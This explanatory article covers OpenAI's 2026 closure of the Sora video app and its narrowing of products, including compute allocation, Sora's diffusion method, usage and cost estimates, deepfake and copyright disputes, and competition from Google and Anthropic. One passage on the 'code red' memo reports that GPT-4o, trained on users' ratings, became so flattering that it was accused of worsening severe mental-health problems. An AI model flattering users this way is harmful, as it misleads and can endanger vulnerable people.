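# OpenAI's closure of Sora and other side projects in its 2026 product consolidation

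## OpenAI's products and the shortage of computing capacity

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 March 2026 it announced the end of Sora, its video-generation model, both as a consumer app and as a service for software developers. Around the same time it shelved or shrank several smaller projects, including shopping inside ChatGPT and a programme of tools for scientists. On 15 May it reorganized its management around this narrower range, putting all its products under one executive, Greg Brockman. The Sora decision came seven weeks before the reorganization, though some reports place it in May.

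OpenAI's public explanation for ending Sora was half a sentence long. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson: "As we focus and compute demand grows". Compute is the processing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run their models. Why growing demand for it would lead OpenAI to close a video app depends on what else the company sells and how those products share the chips.

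### What OpenAI sells and who pays

ChatGPT answers questions, writes text and makes images in a chat window. In May 2026, more than 900 million people used it each week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Anyone can use it for free. Heavier users subscribe to a low-cost tier called Go, to Plus, or to Pro, which cost $100 or $200 a month by late 2026, and companies buy Business and Enterprise plans. Free users take up chip time without paying, which is one reason OpenAI was testing advertisements in the free and low-cost versions in early 2026.

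Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A programmer can ask it to fix a bug and leave it to write and run the code. Codex comes with a ChatGPT subscription. When OpenAI released a desktop app for it in February 2026, it also opened Codex to Free and Go users for a limited time and doubled the usage limits on paid plans, The American Bazaar reported. By July, more than 5 million people used Codex every week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). That is a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, but an agent can work for hours on one request.

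Developers use OpenAI's models in their own software through its API, and they pay according to how much they use. A company that builds a customer-service bot on an OpenAI model is an API customer, and so was a studio that generated clips through the Sora API.

### The wider range of 2025

During 2025, OpenAI added products much faster than it finished them. The Sora app, a social feed of AI-made video, came out in September and went viral. Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, followed in October. OpenAI also began handling purchases inside ChatGPT, set up OpenAI for Science to build tools for researchers, and announced a hardware device with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. The device will not ship before February 2027, according to court filings reported in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

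The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) mocked the approach as "everything all at once yesterday" in his newsletter of 22 March 2026, two days before the Sora announcement. But he also gave the best case for it. If rival companies' models are close to interchangeable, a model alone is a weak basis for a business, and the browser, the video app and the device were attempts to find a more lasting one. On that view, a company that stops experimenting saves chips but loses some chances to find a durable product. Evans doubted that OpenAI knew yet what the right product was, and narrowing the range did not resolve that doubt.

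Some of the new products lasted less than a year. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reported that OpenAI closed Atlas after ten months. OpenAI had by then moved the browser's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app, whereas it gave up Sora as a product altogether.

### One stock of chips

OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Oracle, and it has to arrange capacity well ahead. Brockman has described estimating demand six, twelve and eighteen months out. The stock of chips grows enormously over several years, but it is close to fixed in any given week.

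OpenAI uses its computing capacity to train new models, run experiments to find out what to train next, and serve users. Serving users, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer questions, write code or render video. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. It also estimated that only about a tenth of the research and development money went on the final training runs that produced released models, while the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. These figures are approximate because they rest partly on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

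According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), serving users took roughly half of OpenAI's computing spending in 2025, up from little more than a quarter in 2024, and research took the other half. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, and half of that is more than four times what serving users cost in 2024.

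OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity was relative to what it was trying to do. Its capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates put it slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, though the error ranges overlap heavily, and well ahead of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at about 1.2 million. OpenAI was therefore probably the best-supplied AI developer in the world when it decided it could not spare the capacity for a video app. Anthropic had less capacity but focused much more narrowly on coding and office work.

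When chips are scarce, running one product can mean giving up revenue from another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company runs video on 20 chips that it rents for $2 an hour each. Video brings in $1 per chip-hour, so the company earns $20 an hour, pays $40 and loses $20. Meanwhile, coding customers are waiting for capacity and would pay $5 per chip-hour. If the company moves the 20 chips to coding, they bring in $100 an hour, and the $20 loss becomes a $60 profit. Even if video had brought in $3 per chip-hour, for a profit of $20 an hour, the company would still gain $40 an hour by closing it and moving the chips to coding.

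So it can make sense to close a product that isn't losing money if its chips could be put to better use. If no coding customers were waiting, the 20 chips would stand idle and the company would gain only whatever rent it could stop paying. The example treats all chips as interchangeable, which is only roughly true because OpenAI uses chips from several makers and matches them to different workloads. It also leaves out research, which earns nothing while it runs. Prices can't determine how to divide chips between experiments and paying customers, so executives have to debate it.

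In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation". He said that demand for coding agents was "night and day" before and after December 2025, a kind of jump that chips ordered a year earlier cannot meet. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a company video from around the New Year in which he had already complained that demand for image generation was making it hard to launch features and invest in research. On a podcast that spring, he said OpenAI's compute was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line".

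Brockman has an interest in describing a shortage, because he runs OpenAI's data-center programme and a shortage is the best argument for building more data centers. But Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power for both research and commercial work, and that Sora was using a significant amount of it.

Money and staff look less scarce than computing capacity. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Evans cites a Financial Times report from the same month that it planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Given those plans, it is very unlikely that OpenAI cut products because it couldn't find people to hire. But new engineers still have to learn the work, and managers have limited attention, so "focus" in the spokesperson's statement may well have meant something separate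 from chips.

### The people in charge at the start of 2026

Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive. Since 2025 he had left much of the daily business to others and concentrated on research, compute and safety.

Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's products as chief executive of applications, a post the company created for her in May 2025. The operating chief, Brad Lightcap, and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported to her, according to Сизов (2026) in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*. She had earlier run the Facebook app at Meta and then the grocery-delivery company Instacart, which she took public in 2023. In mid-March 2026, Simo told employees that OpenAI was pausing its "side quests", the executives' phrase for projects outside the main products, to focus on coding and business users.

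Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, was responsible for infrastructure, meaning the chips, the data centers and the software that runs on them. Fortune (2025) called this a "remarkable reemergence" because many people had doubted that he would return from a sabbatical of several months that began in August 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, led the researchers whose experiments and training runs used about half of the compute.

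At the start of the year, Simo was responsible for OpenAI's products and Brockman for the chips they ran on. When Simo went on medical leave in early April, Brockman took over the products as well.

### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. To list, a company has to publish its accounts and describe the risks to its business, and after listing it reports results every quarter. A private company can keep running a popular, loss-making video app for years if a few large backers are patient, but a company preparing to list has to include the app's losses in its prospectus and explain why it keeps the app.

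In May 2026 OpenAI was aiming to go public in the fourth quarter at a valuation of around $852 billion, according to The Next Web, which argued that one platform is easier to present to large investors than a collection of separate apps. Axios added that closing Sora removed a class of copyright and safety problems before a listing. Sora users had made unauthorized videos of public figures, and celebrity estates had complained.

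Both arguments are plausible, but both are reporters' inferences. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned focus and compute but not a listing. The technical and financial reasons are hard to separate, because a product that uses many chips and earns little strains both computing capacity and finances. The March fundraising suggests that OpenAI did not need a listing to pay its bills. Friar made that point to staff in August, when she called the IPO "another fundraise" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

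By then investors wanted a clearer view of the finances. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue and made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses had widened sharply. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety worries seriously but wondered whether future dangers were easier to talk about than present concerns. By December OpenAI had cut the target for a new private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. None of this was known in March, when OpenAI still expected to list within the year.

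### Main events, December 2025 to December 2026

- December 2025: Altman declares a "code red" and tells staff to refocus on ChatGPT.
- February 2026: OpenAI releases the Codex desktop app.
- Mid-March 2026: Simo tells employees that OpenAI is pausing its "side quests".
- 24 March 2026: OpenAI announces the end of Sora and starts winding down its partnership with Disney.
- Early April 2026: Simo goes on medical leave and Brockman takes over products for the time being.
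- 26 April 2026: OpenAI closes the Sora app but keeps the Sora API running for some months.
- 15 May 2026: Brockman takes permanent charge of all products.
- 8 June 2026: OpenAI files confidential listing paperwork, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks with Codex technology built in.
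- 9 July 2026: Simo steps down, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*.
- 9 August 2026: Closing date for Atlas, according to TechNews' *ChatGPT 桌面版內建瀏覽器，ChatGPT Atlas 估 8/9 退場* (2026).
- 11 September 2026: Altman rules out a listing in 2026.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI gives its weekly users as 1.2 billion in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).
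- October 2026: Codex and ChatGPT Work together pass 40 million weekly users, by the count in 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

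## Sora from first preview to falling use, February 2024 to early 2026

Sora began as research into simulating the physical world, and the social app came much later. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who had become close friends during their doctorates at Berkeley, joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could produce such simulations by generating video. On 15 February 2024 their team showed clips of woolly mammoths crossing a snowfield and a stylish woman walking down a neon-lit street in Tokyo. The model had generated the clips, which ran for up to a minute, from written descriptions. The team named the model after the Japanese word for sky, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, the Wall Street Journal's account of the project (Jin and Toonkel, 2026).

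### How Sora turns noise into video

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) came out with the preview. It outlines the method but leaves out the model's size and how the engineers built it.

Sora is a diffusion model, which learns to make video by removing noise. During training, OpenAI uses one network to compress each video in picture size and in time, then cuts the result into spacetime patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. The patches serve the same purpose as tokens, or fragments of words, in a chatbot. OpenAI adds random noise to the patches, and the main network, a transformer like the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the clean originals from the noisy patches and a caption. Because every training video needs a caption, OpenAI trained another model to write them.

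To make a new clip, a language model expands the user's short request into a detailed description. Sora then fills a grid with patches of random noise, and the size of the grid sets the length and shape of the clip. The network estimates what clean patches would look like given the description, removes some of the noise, and repeats the process on the result. After many rounds, a decoder turns the cleaned patches into pixels. Sora works on the whole clip in every round. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers describe this as an advantage over making one frame after another, where quality gets worse as the clip goes on.

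A video clip needs so much computation because the model has to process every patch of the clip in every round. A chatbot runs its network once for each token, or about 400 times for a 300-word answer. If a clip had 50,000 patches and needed 50 rounds, to use invented numbers, the video model would process 2.5 million patches. The true ratio will be different, because the two models differ in size and chips handle many patches in parallel. A standard transformer also compares each patch with every other, so doubling the length of a clip doubles the patches and quadruples the comparisons.

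Prices give a rough measure of the gap between video and text. In November 2025 OpenAI charged API customers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip and about $10 for 750,000 words from its language model GPT-5, according to Forbes (2025). At those prices, a 300-word answer cost 0.4 cents, and one clip cost as much as 250 answers. Asplund (2026) says in *Why Sora failed* that video takes about 100 times as much compute as text. The two figures are about as close as can be expected, since prices are not costs and Asplund doesn't say how long the text is.

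In its technical report, OpenAI said that video quality improved markedly with more training compute and that some abilities appeared without being built in. Objects often continued to exist after something passed in front of them, and scenes kept their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved. The team took this as a sign that larger video models could become general simulators of the physical world. That is a big conclusion to draw from a selection of sample clips without measurements. OpenAI also listed failures, such as glass that did not shatter properly and food that sometimes did not change when people ate it.

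### A feature for subscribers

The public got access on 9 December 2024, when OpenAI released a faster version, Sora Turbo, on its own website. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month at no extra charge, or fewer at higher resolution. Pro subscribers could use it ten times as much and make clips of up to 20 seconds. Plus subscribers were limited to five-second clips, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its Sora video generator generally available* (2024).

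OpenAI was cautious with this release, as the restrictions in *Sora is here* (2024) show. It kept the product from users under 18 and from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Videos carried a visible watermark by default, and hidden data identified them as made with Sora. Only a small group of testers could put a real person's likeness into a clip, because OpenAI worried about deepfakes. The monthly quotas limited how much computing each subscriber could use. Less than ten months later, OpenAI loosened the quotas and the limits on likenesses.

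Sora belonged to a world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, separate from the researchers who built ChatGPT's language models. The team was secretive, and some former employees called it a startup within a startup. Researchers elsewhere in OpenAI could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each group received, and Jin and Toonkel report that Sora's share surprised some of them. Video brought in little money and did nothing to improve the language models.

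In spring 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's top researchers, including Peebles. OpenAI gave Peebles a raise to keep him, and soon afterwards a bigger job overseeing a new video model and a consumer app.

### Sora 2 and the social app

OpenAI released Sora 2 and the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Sora 2 added speech and sound effects and simulated physics more accurately. In older models, a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it because the prompt had asked for a basket, while in Sora 2 the ball bounced off the backboard. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the advance to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT.

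The Sora app showed a vertical feed of short AI-made videos, much like TikTok's. Users could write a prompt to make a ten-second clip or remix someone else's. The app's distinguishing feature was called "cameos". A user made a short recording of their face and voice, which also verified their identity, and could then appear in any scene that they or their friends described. Users decided who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission or remove a video at any time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion* used the original name, but the launch post on OpenAI's website now says "characters". OpenAI renamed the feature after the company Cameo won a legal challenge over the word, according to iAfrica.

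OpenAI tried to address concerns about endless video feeds in its launch post, saying it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to "maximize creation, not consumption". By default, the feed favored videos from people the user followed and videos likely to inspire users to make their own. Users could tell the recommendation system in plain language what they wanted to see, and teenagers had daily viewing limits.

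OpenAI's social network encouraged users to make videos rather than just watch them, which was a sensible enough response to worries about addictive feeds, but expensive. Showing someone a finished video costs very little, so TikTok can afford users who scroll for hours. Generating a new one takes a lot of chip time.

At first, users could make 30 clips a day for free and buy ten more for about $4. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported these terms that autumn, when OpenAI was already planning to reduce the free allowance. By March 2026 the allowance was about five ten-second clips a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Subscribers to Plus could then make a limited number of 15-second clips, and subscribers to Pro could use a better model, Sora 2 Pro, to make clips of up to 25 seconds.

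OpenAI staff tested the app in the week before the launch, and the launch post says that colleagues were making new friends through it. But Jin and Toonkel reported that some employees feared a social app built around engagement would damage OpenAI's brand, and that others worried about letting the public make AI videos at all, even with safeguards. Three former employees told NPR (2025) that the launch did not surprise them, because investors were pressing OpenAI to impress the world again as it had with ChatGPT. Altman defended the app as a way to show people what the technology could do and to build commercial momentum for the company's larger plans, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025).

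### Deepfakes, dead celebrities and copyrighted characters

The consent system let living people record a likeness and decide who had access to it, but it did not protect the dead, and users soon filled the feed with videos of them. Forbes noted that the celebrities in the app's crude comedy clips were "deceased only". Martin Luther King Jr. was a favorite, and users had him announce that he had a dream about a new season of the video game Fortnite or about changing Sora's content rules.

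OpenAI removed King's likeness after his estate complained. AP (2026) reported that the company also restricted videos of other public figures, including Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, but only after an outcry from families and an actors' union. According to TechBriefly, users had also made fake videos of the comedian Robin Williams.

OpenAI also dealt with copyright objections only after releasing the product. At launch, Sora could use copyrighted material unless the owner had opted out, a policy already being challenged in court, so studios had to find out what the model could imitate and then object. Users made clips of Homer Simpson dancing and borrowed freely from Dragon Ball Z and SpongeBob, according to Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day*. The Ankler's *How Hollywood Choked Sora 2's Rise* reports that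 Hollywood resisted together and OpenAI tightened its filters.

In December OpenAI also agreed to a license for more than 200 Disney characters. Sora users had already made Pixar-style versions of the 9/11 attacks and George Floyd's death, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*.

Deepfakes of ordinary people and invented events were harder to stop with a list of forbidden names. One person NPR interviewed warned that a made-up story about an immigrant or a politician could now come with "believable video proof", and that most people lacked the skills or tools to check it. Sora had watermarks, moderation and rules against scams, violence and pornography, but NPR found that some users were already getting around the safeguards ten days after the launch. OpenAI also can't withdraw a clip once someone has reposted it to Instagram.

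### Downloads and daily users

The Sora app reached the top of Apple's App Store after four days and passed a million downloads a day later, faster than ChatGPT had, even though it ran only on iPhones and required an invitation. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* reported that at the end of October OpenAI dropped the invitation requirement for a limited time in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and opened the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. An Android version followed on 4 November.

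Downloads peaked that month. Download figures usually come from Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and spending, but two published versions of its data disagree, one in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* and the other from Broderick and Bumas.

| Period | Neowin, millions of downloads | Broderick and Bumas, millions of downloads |
|---|---|---|
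| 30 September to end of October 2025 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | not given |

The two December figures differ by a million downloads. If Neowin's is right, the decline began in December, but if Broderick and Bumas's is right, downloads held up over Christmas and then fell by more than 60% in January. Neowin's numbers add up to the 9.6 million total installs that The Ankler gives, so they are probably Appfigures' final figures. Sora had about 1.13 million downloads in February, roughly a third of November's total, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*.

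Download counts include people who try an app once and never return. The main source on continued use is Similarweb, a firm that measures web and app traffic. Citing its data, Jin and Toonkel report a worldwide peak of roughly a million users and a later fall to below 500,000, but don't say whether these are daily, weekly or monthly users. Kotaku's retelling and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* both call them daily users, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* gives no period.

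The Journal's figures are almost certainly for daily users. Mordi reports in *OpenAI Sora daily users hit 1M peak then settle at 750K* that Similarweb's count of daily active users on iPhone and Android worldwide peaked at about a million in early November and was around 750,000 from the middle of that month into early December. That peak matches the Journal's, so the figure below 500,000 looks like a later daily count. Asplund's estimate of about 5 million doesn't conflict with these figures because it is for monthly users, and an app can easily have five times as many users in a month as on a typical day.

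Mordi thought the 750,000 figure showed a real user base, which was a fair reading in early December. But if fewer than 500,000 people a day were still using an app with more than 9.6 million installs, about 95% of those installs were idle on a given day.

The reasons people left are less clear. The Ankler attributes much of the decline to Hollywood, arguing that tighter filters and lower limits stopped the kind of clip that had gone viral. The timing fits both that explanation and boredom equally well. Broderick and Bumas found that the most successful reposts on other platforms all dated from the first week or two, when the app was most visible. People could also watch Sora videos without opening Sora, since users posted them to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, which already had an audience. TikTok had over 18 million downloads that December. Rival video models were also improving, and by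 the time OpenAI announced the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th in a public ranking of video models.

### What the videos cost and earned

Two widely circulated figures for Sora's cost differ by a factor of fifteen. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. The larger figure, spending of $15 million a day, first appeared in Forbes on 10 November 2025. Asplund repeated it in April 2026 with the same $1.30 per clip and 40 minutes of chip time, so it appears to be the Forbes estimate rather than independent confirmation.

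Forbes calculated this figure by multiplying the cost of a video by the number of videos posted each day. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second video took a total of about 40 minutes of chip time, spread across four chips working in parallel. At a rental price of just under $2 per chip-hour, each video cost about $1.30. Forbes then took an estimated 4.5 million app users and assumed, on the advice of an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a quarter of them posted ten videos a day. The result is 11.3 million videos and nearly $15 million a day.

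The cost per clip seems reasonable and is close to what OpenAI charged API customers, but the number of clips seems much too high. By Neowin's figures, the app had about 3 million downloads by the end of October, and perhaps another million in the ten days before the article came out. So 4.5 million is roughly everyone who had ever installed it. If a quarter of them posted every day, that would be 1.1 million people, more than Similarweb counted opening the app on its best day.

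The $15 million figure also looks doubtful when converted into clips. At $1.30 each, it would pay for about 11.5 million clips, or between eleven and twelve for each of a million daily users, including those who only came to watch. The free allowance of 30 made this possible, but it is hard to believe as an average.

The smaller figure is more plausible. A million dollars pays for about 770,000 clips, or roughly one per person at the 750,000 daily users of late November and a little over one and a half at 500,000. Changing only the number of users in Forbes's estimate removes most of the gap between the two figures. At the November peak, 250,000 people making ten clips each would produce 2.5 million clips a day, at a cost of about $3.3 million. With 500,000 daily users, the daily cost would be $1.6 million.

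OpenAI's stock of chips provides another check on these figures. At $2 per chip per hour, $15 million a day would rent about 310,000 chips around the clock. That is 18% of the 1.7 million chips Epoch AI estimated for the whole company at the end of 2025, assuming all the chips are H100s. A million dollars a day would rent about 21,000 chips, or a little over 1%.

The $1 million figure is still inexact. It comes from one person, has no date or breakdown, and may or may not include the cost of training new video models. The Forbes estimate left out drafts that users never posted and videos that the filters blocked, which also cost money to make. OpenAI declined to comment on that estimate. But Peebles had already written on 30 October that the economics were "completely unsustainable", so the dispute is only about the size of the losses.

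Users of the app spent about $540,000 on extra videos in December, the best month up to then, and $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success*. These purchases totaled an estimated $2.1 million over the app's lifetime, enough to cover two days of losses at the Journal's rate or less than four hours of spending at Forbes's. The total excludes revenue from API customers and from people who paid for ChatGPT partly to use Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes most of Sora's revenue to those subscribers, but nobody has published how much of their subscription fees should be attributed to Sora.

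Users paid about 40 cents for each extra video. If Mathivanan's estimate is right, OpenAI lost 90 cents on each one, so selling more at that price would have increased its losses.

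## December 2025 to mid-March 2026: competition from Google and Anthropic and the order to narrow the range

OpenAI first ordered a pause on Sora in December 2025, when the app was two months old and still had about 750,000 users a day. The order was part of a memo about ChatGPT, which Sam Altman thought was losing ground to Google. Three months later Fidji Simo told staff to narrow the range of projects again, this time naming Anthropic as the rival.

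### The "code red" memo

On 1 December, Altman told employees he was declaring a "code red" to put more resources into ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, a new version of its main AI model, and had built it into Google Search the same day, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Altman had already warned staff to expect "rough vibes" from Google's revival. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, was also drawing people to Gemini.

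Some of the trouble was OpenAI's own doing, and distraction was probably only part of it. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was colder than its predecessor and less helpful with simple tasks. OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality before it escalated to a "code red", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, reported rumors that many of the company's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones. (Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from large amounts of data.) In August 2026, Altman conceded to TIME that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be" in pre-training and had also made mistakes in product direction, according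 to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026).

The memo called for a faster, more reliable and more personalized ChatGPT, and for better image generation. It also called for "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025). That meant training the model more on users' one-click ratings and less on professional evaluations. OpenAI had done this before with GPT-4o. Daily use jumped, but the model also became so flattering that some people accused it of worsening severe mental-health problems. Altman now believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that and could increase use again without the harm.

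To free people for this work, OpenAI put off its plans for advertising, its personal assistant Pulse, and agents that would help users shop or look after their health. The first reports, including one from the Associated Press (2025), listed these delays. Sora was not on that list, but Schechner and colleagues wrote in a longer account that Altman wanted side projects like it to stop for eight weeks.

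The pause was loose. Within two weeks of the memo, OpenAI announced its Disney deal, which came with a planned $1 billion investment. It seems unlikely that Altman was already planning to close Sora when he agreed to the deal. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* noted that OpenAI's launches seemed to continue at the same pace after the memo.

Code reds were also fairly routine at OpenAI. Mark Chen said so in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), and Kahn and colleagues mention earlier ones over Claude and the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference that a code red was "a way of forcing company focus" at a company "doing a bazillion things". OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, in mid-December and planned to end the code red in late January with a second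 big release. But Simo said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, so the memo can't have contributed much to it.

### Google and the consumer market

Google could put Gemini in front of people who had never looked for a chatbot, because it had nine products with more than a billion users each, including Gmail, Chrome and YouTube. The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and its lead was larger than the difference between these figures because a weekly count leaves out people who use an app less often.

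According to Similarweb, ChatGPT received 64.5% of worldwide visits to AI chatbot websites in January 2026, down from 86.7% a year earlier, while Gemini's share rose from 5.7% to 21.5%. ChatGPT went from having about fifteen times Gemini's traffic to having three times as much. The Next Web was still presenting these January figures as current in May.

ChatGPT's traffic could have grown over the year even as its share fell, if visits to all chatbots together rose by more than about a third. By the end of the year, though, its traffic was falling. Similarweb counted 5.84 billion visits in November, down from just over 6 billion in October. Over the twelve weeks to January, visits to OpenAI fell 22% and visits to Gemini rose 49%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*. Some of OpenAI's drop was due to the winter holidays, when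 total chatbot traffic fell, which makes Gemini's rise more impressive.

Similarweb's traffic shares cover only visitors to chatbot websites. They leave out API use and assistants built into other products, where Google is strongest, so they probably understate its gains. Similarweb sells data to marketers and tells them that optimizing for one AI platform is no longer enough, which gives it a reason to favor a divided market, but not Google in particular. Similarweb's later *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows the trend continuing, with ChatGPT's share at around 53%.

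The pattern was slightly different for phone apps, where Google gained less than half of the share that ChatGPT lost. Fortune (2026) reported data from the research firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and early 2026. Over the same period, Gemini gained 10.5 points and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained 13.6.

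Anthropic's Claude had only 2.0% of chatbot web visits in January, less than Grok or DeepSeek, so an executive who watched only consumer traffic could have ignored Anthropic.

### Anthropic and business customers

Anthropic earned its money from people who used AI for work. Its main product for programmers was Claude Code, a coding agent that competed directly with Codex. Its Cowork product let people who don't write code hand office tasks to the same kind of agent. Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $2.5 billion, while Codex's was just over $1 billion in early 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026).

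That article also says Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise AI market and OpenAI 27%. The numbers come from *2025*, the annual market report of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by each company's usage and checked them against published financial figures. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023 and Anthropic's 12%. In coding alone, it put Anthropic at 54% and OpenAI at 21%.

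Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The report marks this with an asterisk, and OpenAI cited it when it disputed the figures.

The bigger problem is that Menlo's shares, 40% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI, cover only spending on model APIs, not the whole "enterprise AI market". Companies spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025, out of $37 billion on generative AI, so Anthropic's 13-point lead was worth about $1.6 billion. The shares leave out another $7.2 billion spent on general office assistants, a category led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. If OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in that category, it could still have been the larger supplier to business overall.

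Other data from around the same time suggest the opposite. Langfuse (2025), whose software records what companies' AI applications do, reported that OpenAI had 55.3% of use on its platform in September 2025 and Anthropic had 7.3%. These shares measure activity rather than spending, so a cheap model that applications call constantly can have a large share. The sample covers more than 20,000 organizations, but they all chose the same monitoring tool. Neither set of data gives a good estimate of the whole market, and the two differ so much that the exact order in late 2025 is unclear.

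The third measure, Ramp's AI index, is more useful because it comes out every month. Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, and the index gives the share of its American business customers that paid each AI company that month. The figures below are from Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
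|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |

In February 2025, only one business in 25 paid Anthropic. By February 2026, about 70% of first-time buyers choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI picked Anthropic.

The index counts a company with one cheap subscription the same as a company with a contract worth millions. The Decoder introduced the April result by writing that Anthropic now sold more AI to businesses than OpenAI, then explained that the index doesn't track spending. Ramp (2025) acknowledged when it launched the index that it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and that Ramp's customers are probably keener on AI than most. The index also understates Google's share, at under 5%, because Gemini comes with Google's office software at no extra charge.

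OpenAI objected that Ramp's index does not capture multimillion-dollar contracts at large companies. A spokesperson said using it was like estimating global lemon sales from "my kid's lemonade stand". Ramp's co-founder Eric Glyman replied that Ramp handles payments worth up to 1% of American GDP and that its results fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures. The Financial Times' *Anthropic closes in on OpenAI as US business use surges* reports both remarks. Benedict Evans also had doubts about the sample.

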